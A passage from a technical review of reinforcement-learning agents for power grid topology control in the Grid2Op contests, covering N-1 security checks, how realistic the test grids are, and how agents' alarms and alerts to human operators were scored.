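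Baidu's agent survived all 864 steps without attacks, but only 155 against weighted random attacks and seven against the learned attacker. These results matter for sabotage but are a poor guide to ordinary faults, because an attack every 50 steps means almost six a day, compared with one a day in the contest. Keeping an agent's code secret would be a weak defence against sabotage, because an attacker trained against KAIST's agent also cut the survival of the third-placed spring 2020 agent from 451 steps to 98, apparently because it had learned which lines were critical.

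### Building the N-1 check into an agent

An agent can check for line failures itself before it acts. For each candidate action $a$, it calculates the worst loading that any single outage could cause:

$$\rho^{\text{N-1}}(a) = \max_{c \in C}\; \max_{l}\; \rho_l(a, c)$$

Here $C$ is the set of single outages, and $\rho_l(a,c)$ is the loading on line $l$ after action $a$ and outage $c$. If an outage ends the game, the value is infinite. The action leaves the grid secure against the outages in $C$ if the result is at most 100%.

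De Jong and colleagues built a rule-based agent around this formula. It does nothing until a line reaches 97% of its limit. Then it simulates every action, keeps those that leave all loadings below 100% if there is no further outage, and picks the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If no action meets that limit, or if each remaining action could be followed by an outage that ends the game, it acts like the greedy agent.

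The difficulty is the number of power flow calculations. Hassouna and colleagues' agent has 2,030 actions to choose from, and they exclude one of the 2022 grid's 186 lines from the check, so each action takes one calculation with no outage and 185 with one:

$$2{,}030 \times (1 + 185) = 377{,}580$$

This check covers only the loss of lines, at a single moment. The criterion also covers the loss of generators, of which this grid has 62, and a TSO may have to consider other faults, such as the loss of a busbar. The layout must also remain secure over the coming hours. Omnes and colleagues note that operators are moving from a check every three hours to one every 15 minutes, or twelve times as many.

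Hassouna and colleagues check only the ten actions that their neural network ranks highest, which cuts the number of calculations about 200-fold, to 1,860. If all ten would leave an overload after some outage, the agent ignores outages and takes the action with the lowest loading at present. The weakness of this shortcut is that the check stops affecting the decision when the grid is under the most stress.

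*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) requires every busbar in use to have at least two lines, a safeguard that takes less computation because it needs no simulation. The paper calls the resulting layouts "structurally N-1 secure". On the 14-substation grid, the rule reduces the list of actions from 178 to 73. The word "structurally" is an important qualification because the power from a lost line can still overload another line.

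Both agents that simulate outages leave some out. Hassouna and colleagues exclude line 93 because earlier research found that its loss inevitably starts a cascade within three steps. De Jong and colleagues exclude the lines whose loss made their grid almost impossible to operate. These exclusions are reasonable for an agent, since simulating an outage that no action can fix doesn't help it choose an action. But these grids fail the N-1 criterion whatever the agent does, and a real TSO could not leave out the outages it finds hardest.

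An easier problem to fix is that the agents check the effects of an outage only when a line is already near its limit. If the generators in the three-line example sent 130 MW, line 1 would be at 87%, too low to trigger either agent, but the loss of line 2 would push it to 116%. Checking the present layout at every step would take only 186 calculations per step on the 2022 grid, few enough for an agent to run. It could then start looking for a remedy whenever the worst-case loading exceeded 100%.

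### How much the check helps

De Jong and colleagues tested their agents on single days with two unplanned four-hour outages. In their hybrid agents, the imitating network proposes actions while loadings are below 100%, and a rule-based agent takes over above that.

| Agent | Days completed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 46.6% | Almost none |
| Greedy | 81.8% | 677 ms |
| N-1 | 92.4% | 4,700 ms |
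| Network with greedy agent | 93.8% | 33 ms |
| Network with N-1 agent | 95.2% | 93 ms |

The N-1 agent failed on 7.6% of days, compared with 18.2% for the greedy agent. De Jong and colleagues had the greedy agent take over from the N-1 agent during outages, so the whole improvement must come from what the N-1 agent did while every line was in service. This is the best evidence in these studies that preparing for a fault helps an agent, although the outages were on six lines that the agent had specifically checked.

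The hybrids beat the agents they learned from, which is surprising. De Jong and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the network favours common actions, which work in many grid states, over rare actions that suit only a few. The better hybrid is about 50 times faster than the N-1 agent and fails less often, both of which matter in a control room.

Hassouna and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Adding the N-1 check to their soft-label agent raised its mean score by only 0.59 points. With standard deviations of more than three points over 20 seeds, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Their significance tests compare the N-1 version with other agents but not with the same agent without the check. The gain may be small partly because the network had learned to rank actions by their effect on the intact grid, so its ten highest-ranked actions may not have included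 the most secure ones. The contest score would also not reflect any extra security that no attack tested.

Peter and Korkali (2024) tested an agent against several outages at once in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The agent has one policy for normal conditions and another for heavily loaded lines. They started the 14-substation grid with every combination of one to five failed lines, raised the load by 25% and added an aggressive opponent. On their survival measure, the agent scored 95.10 after one initial failure and 99.11 after five. Without an agent, the scores were 70.20 and 0.93.

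These results are a doubtful measure of security. Losing five lines should be harder to withstand than losing one. On a similar version of this grid, de Jong and colleagues found a line whose loss makes the grid invalid outright, and any given line appears in a quarter of all five-line combinations. An agent could hardly score 99 unless it could reconnect lines quickly or the test left out combinations that include such a line. Peter and Korkali also compare their agent only with having no agent. A simple program that reconnects lines would have been a more informative comparison.

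### Security as a constraint during training

Safe reinforcement learning tries to teach an agent to respect limits instead of checking each action when it runs. The agent maximises its reward while keeping a second quantity, the safety cost, below a set level:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\right] \le d$$

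where $C_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the level allowed. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, apply this idea to grid control. Their agent has a second critic that predicts future safety costs, and training penalises the policy when the prediction is too high. A language model also proposes alternatives to actions that went badly in training. The simulator runs each alternative, and the agent learns from the results. The finished agent doesn't need the language model.

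Zhang and colleagues' agent kept the 118-substation grid running for an average of 357 steps, compared with 92 for ordinary soft actor-critic and 271 for a version with the safety critic but without the new language-model component. The share of steps with an overload fell from 1.03% to 0.42%. These are large improvements over the other learned agents, but the grid still blacked out after an average of about 30 hours in a week-long scenario. The results for the 36-substation grid are less clear, because the reported average of 1,028 steps exceeds the 864 steps they give as the length of a test.

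A low overload rate can also be misleading. On the smaller grid, a method based on physical rules had the lowest rate, 0.45%, but survived only half as long as Zhang and colleagues' agent. A grid can go from no overloads to a blackout within a few steps, which barely raises the average overload rate.

The main limitation is the definition of $C_t$, which measures the share of substations with a voltage outside the permitted range and the share of lines above their limit at the present step. An agent can keep $C_t$ at zero on a grid that would collapse if one line failed. Replacing $C_t$ with the share of single outages that cause an overload would bring the N-1 criterion into training. This would add about 1.9 million power flow calculations to the 10,000 training steps on the larger grid. At the 2.8 milliseconds measured on the 14-substation grid, they would take about an hour and a half,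 and probably several times that on the larger grid. Zhang and colleagues' training already takes 35 hours, so the extra time looks acceptable. The constraint would still apply to an average, so it would not rule out an insecure action in a particular case.

### Can quick correction replace prevention?

Preventive security costs money every hour, even though most lines rarely fail. In the three-line example, the TSO would have to pay for redispatch as long as demand stayed high. If an agent could redispatch within minutes of a fault, the TSO would pay only after a line failed and could use more of the grid's capacity the rest of the time. The simulated protection rules leave time for this, since a moderate overload can last ten to fifteen minutes before the line trips. Omnes and colleagues' explanation of Huawei's score suggests that some agents already work this way.

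Some faults leave no time for correction. In the contests, a severely overloaded line trips immediately, and a generator is disconnected as soon as it loses its only line. A transmission system operator would need preventive measures against these faults no matter how good the agent was.

For the remaining faults, the agent must almost never fail to act in time. The winner of the 2021 contest kept the grid running for about 132 simulated days in total, with roughly one attack a day, and failed eight times. If attacks caused all eight failures, it failed about once every 17 attacks. At that rate, a TSO with 100 line faults a year would have about six failures a year, though this is not a forecast for a real grid. To have only one failure in 50 years, the TSO would need an agent that failed after at most one fault in 5,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the agent would have to handle about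 15,000 representative faults without failing.

Marot (2022), one of the organisers, describes the competition agents in the presentation *AI assistant congestion management* as "still far from a near perfect autonomous-only agent". He proposes leaving control with the operator, which makes correction after a fault slower. The 2021 contest treated 35 minutes as the ideal warning for an operator to study a problem, and gave no credit for warnings in the last ten minutes. An overloaded line would usually trip before an operator with no prepared remedy had finished such a study.

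A TSO could instead prepare the corrections in advance. For each possible outage, the agent would look for an action that brings every line back within its limits, and check that nothing trips before the operator can carry it out. If no such action exists, the TSO has to change the grid before the outage. Testing all 2,030 actions for each of 185 outages would take about 376,000 calculations for one layout of the 2022 grid, almost as many as the full N-1 search. Operators could examine the resulting list of remedies before any line failed, but the TSO would need to update it as demand and generation changed.

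## How closely the test grids resemble real ones

The learned agents described so far all ran on grids derived from two textbook examples, and the organisers generated the power plants, weather and demand by computer. Grid2Op solves the standard AC power flow equations, so its physics is not the main weakness. How well a score carries over to a real grid depends more on the inputs the organisers chose for those equations and on which of an operator's other constraints they left out.

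### How the organisers build a grid

The two textbook examples are the IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus cases, which power engineers have used for decades to compare software. A bus is an electrical node, and in the competitions each one becomes a substation. Both cases are simplified models of part of the American Midwest's grid in the early 1960s. They give the lines' layout and electrical properties, along with demand and generation at a single moment. An agent also needs data on thermal limits, different types of power plant, and weeks of changing weather and demand.

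The organisers had to choose all of these. In 2019, for example, their choice of thermal limits determined how often lines overloaded. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) uses different limits on the same 14-substation grid, which sharpen the contrast between its high-voltage and low-voltage parts. How hard the grid is to run therefore depends partly on the choices made in preparing it.

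Test grid designers also choose the power plants. De Jong and colleagues' version of the small grid has one nuclear, one solar, one wind and two thermal plants. On the 118-substation grid, the organisers changed the energy mix between contests but kept 186 lines. This can put plants where the lines cannot carry their output, as happened at one substation in late 2020. A TSO would normally try to reinforce the lines or refuse new connections before that happened, although real grids also have such bottlenecks where wind and solar plants are built faster than lines.

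### How Chronix2Grid writes a scenario

The demand and generation series come from Chronix2Grid, a program that RTE wrote. Chronix2Grid's *Getting Started* divides the work into four steps:

1. Generate the demand at each point of consumption. The random part of the demand is correlated in space and time, according to Chronix2Grid's *Interface API Overview*.
2. Generate the output of each wind and solar plant.
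3. Estimate the energy that the lines will lose as heat.
4. Decide how much each remaining plant produces.

The fourth step is an optimisation. Chronix2Grid's *Description of implemented models* explains that it looks for the cheapest way to meet whatever demand wind and solar leave over. In outline, it solves

$$\min \sum_t \sum_g c_g\, p_{g,t} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_g p_{g,t} = D_t - R_t + L_t$$

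where $p_{g,t}$ is the output of plant $g$ at time $t$, $c_g$ is its cost, $D_t$ is total demand, $R_t$ is wind and solar output, and $L_t$ is the estimated loss. Each plant must also stay between its minimum and maximum output and change its output no faster than it physically can. Hydropower has to follow a seasonal pattern based on French reservoirs. The program can then run the result through Grid2Op to calculate the losses more accurately, and adjust one plant's output to match.

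The documented constraints don't include line limits, so the plants run as if the grid could carry any flow, and the agent has to deal with the resulting congestion. This resembles European electricity markets, which also ignore most line limits within a country and leave the transmission system operator to relieve the congestion.

*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) points out that an environment with stored scenarios gives agents little variety, although an opponent partly makes up for this. Participants in 2022 could also generate more scenarios, but these would follow the same statistical method, so an agent could train on a thousand years of them without encountering a kind of weather that the method leaves out.

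### Comparing the scenarios with real data

RTE took steps to make the series realistic. In 2022, the consumption and weather data behind them came from RTE's own studies, according to Serré and colleagues. Chronix2Grid also calibrates its output on reference data and includes about twenty indicators, described in its *KPI*, for comparing the two. Some are basic checks, such as how much solar power the scenario produces at night. Others compare demand by day of the week, the correlation between wind farms, or how quickly total nuclear output changes.

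The reference data come from three French regions with different climates. One set is RTE's published production figures. The other, used for scenarios that contain only wind and solar, comes from Renewables.ninja, a website that calculates what a plant would have produced from weather records, so that check compares one model's output with another's.

Chronix2Grid's documentation explains how to make these comparisons, but it gives no results for the contests' scenarios and no standard that those scenarios had to meet. By contrast, Li, Yeo and colleagues (2019), in *The Creation and Validation of Load Time Series*, built demand series for a synthetic grid with 10,000 buses and published validation metrics along with the method.

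A synthetic grid could match a real one on every indicator and still overload differently, because the indicators describe only the power that enters and leaves the grid. The agent's job is to manage the flows on the lines, which also depend on a layout from the 1960s. Whether those flows cause overloads depends on the limits that the organisers chose. A more useful test would compare how often lines overload on the synthetic and real grids, how long the overloads last, and how many lines they affect at once.

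Outside researchers would struggle to run that test. *A large synthetic dataset for machine learning applications in power transmission grids*, which offers 20 years of artificial hourly data for the European grid, describes real operating data as "hard if not impossible to access". But RTE has its own records and could publish the comparison without publishing the data.

### What the simulated grid leaves out

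The table compares the contest environments with a real grid. "Too high" means that an agent would probably do worse on a real grid than its score suggests.

| Feature | Real grid | Contest environments | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Hundreds to thousands of nodes | 14 to 118 substations; Grid2Op can include larger grids | Too high |
| Substation layout | Fixed arrangements of breakers and busbars | Simplified: two busbars, and any element can join either | Mostly too high |
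| Voltage limits | Operators must respect them | Simplified: calculated but not scored | Too high |
| Stability | Grid must settle after a disturbance | Left out | Too high |
| Protection | Relays with settings for each line | Simplified: the same overload rule for every line | Could go either way |
| Short-circuit limits | Breakers must be able to interrupt a fault | Left out | Too high |
| Switches without remote control | Someone has to go to the site | Left out, but designers can remove those actions | Too high |
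| Switch wear | Each operation uses up some service life | Simplified: a waiting time after each change | Slightly too high |
| Measurements | Contain errors and gaps | Left out: the agent sees the exact, complete state | Too high |
| Forecasts | Errors often affect a whole region | Simplified: random noise, no faults | Probably too high |
| Neighbouring grids | Flows cross borders and affect other TSOs | Left out | Unclear |
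| Staff time | Engineers check and carry out each change | Simplified: limits on changes per step | Too high |
| Other remedies | Voltage control, phase-shifting transformers | Left out | Too low |

Most of the omissions make the task easier, but those in the last row make it harder. Phase-shifting transformers let operators shift power from one route to another, and better voltage control might have let agents finish some of the weeks that none finished in 2020. These judgements cover only the direction of each effect. To measure its size, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same weeks and add one constraint at a time.

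#### Size and substation layout

Marot and colleagues called the 2020 grid "realistically-sized". Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) in effect disagree in *RL2Grid*, noting that real systems can have thousands of buses and calling for larger test grids. Staff of RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and the British operator National Grid ESO contributed to their benchmark, which builds on Grid2Op.

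Grid size matters most for agents that check for line failures. A grid ten times as large has roughly ten times as many actions and ten times as many possible outages, and each calculation takes perhaps ten times as long, so checking every action against every outage takes about a thousand times as long. A TSO can avoid much of this computation by searching only around the congested area. TenneT's control room tool covers just eight substations, according to de Jong and colleagues.

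Substations of any size in the test grids may allow arrangements that real ones don't. Marchesini and colleagues write that operators cannot connect every element to every busbar, and that a substation can connect only a limited number of elements. The large substation with 17 elements has 65,536 distinct arrangements, but only 4,096 would remain if five of those elements had to stay on one busbar. This would make the search easier, but it may rule out the best remedy. Teams would also have to rebuild their action lists for the real layouts.

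#### Limits that a power flow does not show

*Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on real topology actions. Only four fit directly into the optimisation software it describes: current and voltage limits, the same limits on neighbouring and underlying grids, keeping the grid connected, and planned equipment outages. The other ten include short-circuit current, stability, switching order, staff availability, and whether operators could still restore the grid after a blackout.

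The contests cover the first of these four in part, as well as connectedness and planned outages. An optimiser would also leave most of the missing constraints for an engineer to check, so their absence is a reason to distrust any automatic topology proposal, whether it comes from an optimiser or a reinforcement learning agent.

The three-line grid from the first section shows how a limit of this kind works. After the split at substation A, line 1 carries 70 MW through a reactance of 1, so the phase angle between its ends is 70 units. Lines 2 and 3 each carry 45 MW through a reactance of 2, which gives an angle of 90. The phase angles of the two busbars at A therefore differ by 20 units. Reconnecting the busbars removes this difference at once and makes the flows jump, so TSOs limit how large it may be. An operator might have to change generation before undoing the split. In the contests,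 an agent can reconnect the busbars without changing generation first, once the waiting time is over.

Short-circuit limits can rule out a layout even when every line loading is acceptable. During a short circuit, far more current than usual flows into the fault, and the circuit breakers must be able to interrupt it. Connecting more equipment to the same node generally raises that current. An ordinary power flow calculation doesn't include the fault, so the agent's simulations would not reveal the problem.

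Gardner and colleagues explain that German TSOs mostly satisfy such constraints by keeping to a default layout that has worked before. If they change it, they have to validate all the relevant constraints again. Operators therefore have a reason to prefer agents that make few changes and return to the original layout, but the contests don't directly reward either behavior.

#### Switching, wear and staff time

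Gardner and colleagues also show that an optimal plan can be very different from one operators would accept. They tested their software on a 120-bus grid based on the IEEE 118-bus case and modelled on Germany in 2037. Over 12 hours, adding topology actions reduced the optimiser's cost measure by 47.3%, but the plan needed 76 changes. They did not expect operators to accept so much switching and checking. Keeping a single layout from the sixth hour onwards raised the cost measure by at most 0.5%.

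If this result is typical, limits on staff time might reduce an agent's performance very little, provided the agent took them into account. The contests gave agents little incentive to do so, because an agent can obey the limits on changes per step and still make changes all day.

Equipment wear is probably a smaller problem. Marchesini and colleagues note that engineers still debate how often operators can safely switch each component, but Han, Xu and Hill (2026) write in *Power Grid Topology Control* that circuit breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. In late 2020, Baidu's agent made 299 substation changes over 24 test weeks, some of which it did not finish. That is about 15 changes per week of operation, or nearly 800 a year across 18 substations. If a quarter of these were at one substation and each moved the same breaker, that breaker would take about 50 years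 to reach 10,000 operations. But Han and colleagues' figure is for circuit breakers, and moving equipment between busbars also uses simpler switches that may wear out sooner.

#### What the agent knows

The contest agents see the present state of the grid completely and without error. A control room has to estimate that state from measurements, some of which may be wrong or missing. Errors in the estimate matter because almost all successful agents choose between actions by comparing predicted line loadings. If the best two actions differ by one percentage point and the estimates are off by three, the agent can't reliably tell which action is better. An agent that waits until a line's estimated loading reaches 99% of its limit could also act too late if the true loading is already 102%.

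Forecast errors in the contests are probably too mild. Chronix2Grid lets users set only the standard deviation of the forecast noise. If it draws that noise separately for each plant, the errors partly cancel out. On a real grid, a storm that arrives two hours early makes the forecasts for all the wind farms in a region wrong in the same direction, and the errors add up on the lines that carry their power.

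The contests also treat overloads more leniently than real operators do. An agent loses no points for an overload that it clears before the line trips. Marchesini and colleagues write that real operators try to prevent overheating "at all costs", and suggest penalizing agents for overloads. On a real grid, operators would probably stop trusting an agent that habitually corrected overloads at the last moment, long before it caused a blackout.

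### Transfer to grids an agent has not seen

An imperfect test grid would matter less if agents could apply what they learned to other grids. De Jong and colleagues tested a mild version of this on the 14-substation grid. They trained neural networks by imitation on the full grid and on versions with one of six lines out of service, then tested them on versions with one of two other lines out.

De Jong and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with graph neural networks. The usual graph of a grid links only elements on the same busbar, so information about the substation's other busbar has to travel a long path through the graph, even though an action may move equipment there. The researchers added links between the two busbars. On the outages used in training, their graph network chose the same action as its teacher 78.5% of the time, and the ordinary network 76.6%. On the new outages,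 the graph network fell to 65.1% and the ordinary one to 34.7%. A graph network trained on the new outages reached 80.7%.

Differences in the share of days completed were much smaller:

| Use of the network's choice | Ordinary network | Graph network | Graph network trained on these outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out directly | 83.7% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Simulated first, cancelled if it would cause an overload | 87.9% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
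| Simulated first, with the greedy agent taking over during overloads | 93.2% | 94.7% | 97.8% |

A wrong choice often does no harm, because several actions may solve the same problem. Simulation also makes up for much of what the network hasn't learned. The greedy agent, which has no training to transfer, completed 86.3% of days by itself, more than the ordinary network did without simulation.

However, even with simulation and the greedy agent's help, the graph network failed on 5.3% of days, against 2.2% for the one trained on the right outages. A TSO would therefore benefit from retraining after the grid changes, but it could not prepare for every combination of outages. The 118-substation grid has 186 possible single line outages and 17,205 possible pairs, and large grids often have several lines out for maintenance at once.

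Moving to a different grid is harder. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tested this on a related task, predicting the cheapest plant outputs that respect the grid's limits. The researchers trained a graph network on grids with 14 to 500 buses and applied it to one with 2,000. Without further training, its predictions were worse by orders of magnitude. They then trained it further on a sample from the large grid equal to 5% of the full training data. The costs of its solutions came within 0.5% of the optimum, compared with 1.4% for a network trained from scratch on the same sample.

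If grid control works the same way, training on synthetic grids could reduce how much data a TSO needs from its own grid, but could not replace that data. Predicting one good solution is also easier than making a week of decisions that each affect the next. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* suggests using an agent trained on a small grid as the starting point for training on a larger one, but its experiments cover only the 14-substation grid.

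A training method that works on a small grid may not work on a larger one. Marchesini and colleagues trained a separate PPO agent for each grid, gave each agent 50 topology actions, and had it do nothing while all lines were below 95% of their limits. The agent for the 14-substation grid survived 99% of a month, but the agent for a 118-substation grid with planned maintenance survived only 13%. Better agents are possible, since 50 actions are very few for the larger grid and the researchers trained for at most 48 hours.

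### The case for an open benchmark

The organisers defend their test grids by arguing that a realistic but closed problem would have attracted few researchers. Kelly and colleagues say the aim was to test the potential of reinforcement learning, a more modest goal than approving a product for a control room. Marot and colleagues argue that the method had remained niche in power systems, probably because the field lacked a large benchmark and a widely used framework. Using a synthetic grid also avoids publishing sensitive details of a national one and lets anyone repeat an experiment.

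The results support at least the first part of this argument. The late 2020 contest drew hundreds of participants, and Baidu's winning team had no background in power systems. The contests also gave researchers a common set of tools, which most of the controlled studies in earlier sections use.

The drawback is that participants optimise for the problem as the organisers set it. Much of the leading teams' effort went into action lists and thresholds for one grid, and these are the parts least likely to carry over. The procedure of shortlisting actions and simulating them should carry over better, because a TSO can use its own simulator and action list. Marchesini and colleagues, who include two of the contests' organisers, call their own benchmark "only a first step" and say that a deployed system will need more realistic environments.

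Grid2Op separates the agent from the program that calculates the power flows, so users can replace the standard simulator with an industrial one. Marot and colleagues give the example of PowSyBl, an open-source collection of grid simulation tools. AI4Europe's *AIRGo* describes a dataset that demonstrates this connection on "case 1888", a model of the French high-voltage grid with 290 producers and 1,000 loads, based on RTE snapshots. The network is realistic in size, but a script generated the month of demand and production data that comes with it. The demonstration shows that Grid2Op can run a grid model of this size, but it doesn't show that an agent can control one.

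The European project AI4REALNET, whose partners include RTE and TenneT, has taken the software closer to a TSO. Bessa's *AINETUS* presents a platform that combines Grid2Op, learned agents and a screen for operators. The components were due to be put together on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. This would test whether the software runs on a TSO's computers, which is a much smaller step than connecting it to live grid data.

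Real layouts are now available too. LF Energy's *OpenSynth Expands With D-GITT & RTE7000* (2026) describes an RTE dataset that records the positions of circuit breakers and other switches across about 7,000 nodes of the French grid, every five minutes from 2021 to 2023. Researchers could use it to replace the two-busbar substations with real ones. They could also count how often RTE's operators change each substation and judge an agent's switching against that. The dataset contains no demand, generation or line flows, so anyone who wants to run an agent on it still has to invent them.

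## Experiments that put a human operator in the loop

Marot proposes an assistant that leaves control with the operator. Such an assistant is useful only if operators notice its warnings, understand its advice and recognise when the advice is wrong. The 2021 contest came closest to testing this, by rewarding agents for warning of their own failures.

### How an agent could call for help

The contest, part of the automated planning conference ICAPS, attracted 100 participants. As in earlier years, each agent ran the 36-substation grid by itself, but it could now also raise an alarm when it predicted that its actions might not be enough, and identify which of three areas was in danger.

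*Learning to run a power network with trust* argues that an agent that sometimes fails can still be useful if the operator knows when to take over, and that good warnings would spare the operator from watching it constantly. The paper borrows Charles Green's "trust equation", in which trust depends on reliability, credibility and intimacy. For a grid agent, reliability includes recognizing its own limits, and credibility includes specifying when and where a problem will start. Intimacy means taking account of the operator's state, above all by not raising too many alarms.

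An agent that raised an alarm every five minutes would never miss a failure, so the organisers gave each agent an attention budget, $\alpha$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm} \\ \min(3,\; \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so the budget refills by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget can raise three alarms in a row, but must then wait 16 hours for the next one.

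### Scoring a warning

The alarm score made up 30% of the total. For each week, an agent received:

- 100 points if it completed the week, however many alarms it had raised
- up to 100 points if it failed after a valid alarm, meaning one raised between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout
- −200 points if it failed without a valid alarm

The best time for an alarm was 35 minutes before the blackout, and an alarm for the wrong area earned two thirds of the points. The paper prints this formula for a valid alarm:

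$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{|35 - m|}{25}\right) F$$

Here $m$ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, and $F$ is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one.

The published results do not fit this formula. In one December week, the winning agent raised its alarm 45 minutes before the blackout, ten minutes from the ideal time. The formula gives 60 points if the alarm named the right area and 40 if it named the wrong one, but the paper lists a score of 56. Squaring the time penalty produces that score for a wrong area, because the time factor becomes $1 - (10/25)^2$, or 0.84, and two thirds of 84 is 56.

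The same correction works for every other valid alarm by the top two agents. One alarm, exactly 35 minutes ahead and in the right area, scored 100 under either formula. The others all fit the wrong-area factor:

| Minutes before the blackout | Printed formula, wrong area | Squared penalty, wrong area | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.3 | 24.0 | 24 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
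| 40 | 53.3 | 64.0 | 64 |
| 45 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 56 |

The match with the published scores leaves little doubt that the organisers used a squared penalty with the two-thirds factor. This was more lenient than the printed formula, so an alarm 15 minutes from the ideal time kept 64% of its points instead of 40%. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, which defines a reward for training agents, also squares the penalty, but it halves the points for a wrong area, so it isn't exactly what the organisers used for the ranking. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* takes the official alarm score from a separate piece of code.

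The ten-minute limit was much harsher. An alarm raised exactly ten minutes before a blackout scored −200, the same as no alarm, while one raised a single step earlier earned at least 24 points.

### What the best agents achieved

The final leaderboard in *Learning to run a power network with trust* gives these scores:

| Agent | Total | Operating cost | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
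| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| Maze-RL | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

Alarms account for 6.2 points of the winner's 9.8-point lead, but the top five would have finished in the same order on operating cost alone. One reason is that the alarm score partly measures survival, since an agent gets 100 points for every week it completes. This makes it hard to tell from the ranking whether some agents were better at warning the operator or better at running the grid.

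The winner and the runner-up each failed in eight of the test weeks, and seven of those weeks were the same for both. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its failures and the runner-up before four. This difference is too small to show that the winner was better at predicting its failures.

The winner raised an alarm in each of its other three failures, but only ten minutes before the blackout, as did the runner-up in three of its four. If five minutes' warning had been enough to count, the winner would have warned of all eight failures. The late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line, and the blackout then came too soon for the alarm to count. The contest did not test what an operator could do in ten minutes, so it doesn't show whether such a late warning is useful.

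Only one of the nine valid warnings earned full points for identifying the area. An agent that picked one of the three areas at random would be right about three times in nine, so there is no sign that these agents could tell where a failure would start. Some of the other eight warnings may have named several areas, including the right one. RTE's training reward gives no bonus for such alarms, and the official score may have worked the same way.

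Most alarms were not followed by the failure they warned of. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 83 over about 132 simulated days. That is about 17 alarms for each failure it validly announced, compared with about 26 for the runner-up. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because the agent may have gone on to avoid a real danger. An operator would still have stopped to investigate one of the winner's alarms about every day and a half, usually without having to take over.

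The winning agent used a neural network to search for sequences of up to four actions, simulated the most promising ones, and raised an alarm only if none of them would clear the overload. The runner-up used rules to raise alarms in response to overloads and disconnected lines, and a learned model added further alarms when it rated one as at least 70% appropriate. The runner-up had too little budget for another alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

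In one January week, the runner-up made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its original layout, and the grid blacked out on the third day. The agent had raised its last alarm 75 minutes earlier, too early to count, and had no budget left for another. The winner got through the same difficulty with four actions. It failed near the end of the week, but it had saved enough budget to raise an alarm 20 minutes ahead.

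The published alarm scores for individual weeks average 55.4 for the winner and 41.1 for the runner-up, but the leaderboard lists 51.94 and 31.17. The two sets may come from different runs. The winner leads in both, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

The paper concludes that the two agents "cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough". According to the paper, their reliability is good, but their warnings are too imprecise about time and place, and they use the operator's attention too carelessly. A search for agents that deliberately caused a blackout at the right moment after an alarm, to collect the points, found none.

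### Why a better agent is harder to warn about

The organisers' simple alarm rule, which reacts to overloads while a line is out, gave more successful warnings for the do-nothing agent than for a skilled agent that simulates its actions. The do-nothing agent never repairs anything, so a blackout is almost certain when one line is out and another is overloaded. The skilled agent often clears the same overload within a few minutes, making the alarm unnecessary and using up budget that the agent may need later. The skilled agent's remaining failures are also harder to predict, because they either defeated its own simulations or came too soon after an attack for an alarm to arrive in time.

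The gap between the two agents was small enough to be due to chance under the first version of the rule, but it doubled once the rule also simulated line outages. The skilled agent's warnings improved less than the other agent's, probably because the simulations covered the outage but not every action the agent might take in response.

If this holds generally, improving an agent removes its predictable failures first and leaves the surprising ones, so the operator needs fewer warnings but can rely on them less. The winner's approach avoids part of this problem by basing the alarm on whether the agent has found a remedy instead of on the state of the grid alone. The organisers suggest training a separate model to predict failures, and the runner-up's learned model did improve its alarm score by a few points on validation weeks.

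### Alerts in the 2023 contest

In 2021, agents had to raise an alarm when they predicted a blackout. The Paris region contest in 2023 replaced these alarms with alerts, each of which names a line and means that the agent may be unable to keep the grid running for an hour if that line fails. According to Lefieux's (2023) slides about the contest, alerts are meant to tell operators when "closer supervision is needed".

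The agent therefore doesn't have to guess when the opponent will attack. It has to send the alert before the attack, and the code then checks whether the grid is still running twelve steps later. The default reward in Grid2Op for training such agents works like this:

| | Grid survives the hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for the attacked line | −1 | +2 |
| No alert for the attacked line | +1 | −10 |

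These numbers determine how cautious an agent should be. Let $p$ be the probability that losing a certain line would lead to a blackout within the hour. If the opponent attacks that line, an alert earns $3p - 1$ on average and silence earns $1 - 11p$. The alert earns more when $p$ is above 1/7, or about 14%. An agent trained on this reward should therefore send an alert even if it would probably avoid a blackout. The contest's official scoring may have used other values, so its threshold may have been different.

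This reward does not penalize alerts for lines that the opponent never attacks, but an operator would still have to read them. One of Grid2Op's example agents limits the number of alerts by simulating the loss of each attackable line and sending alerts only for those whose loss would be worst, up to 30% of the lines by default.

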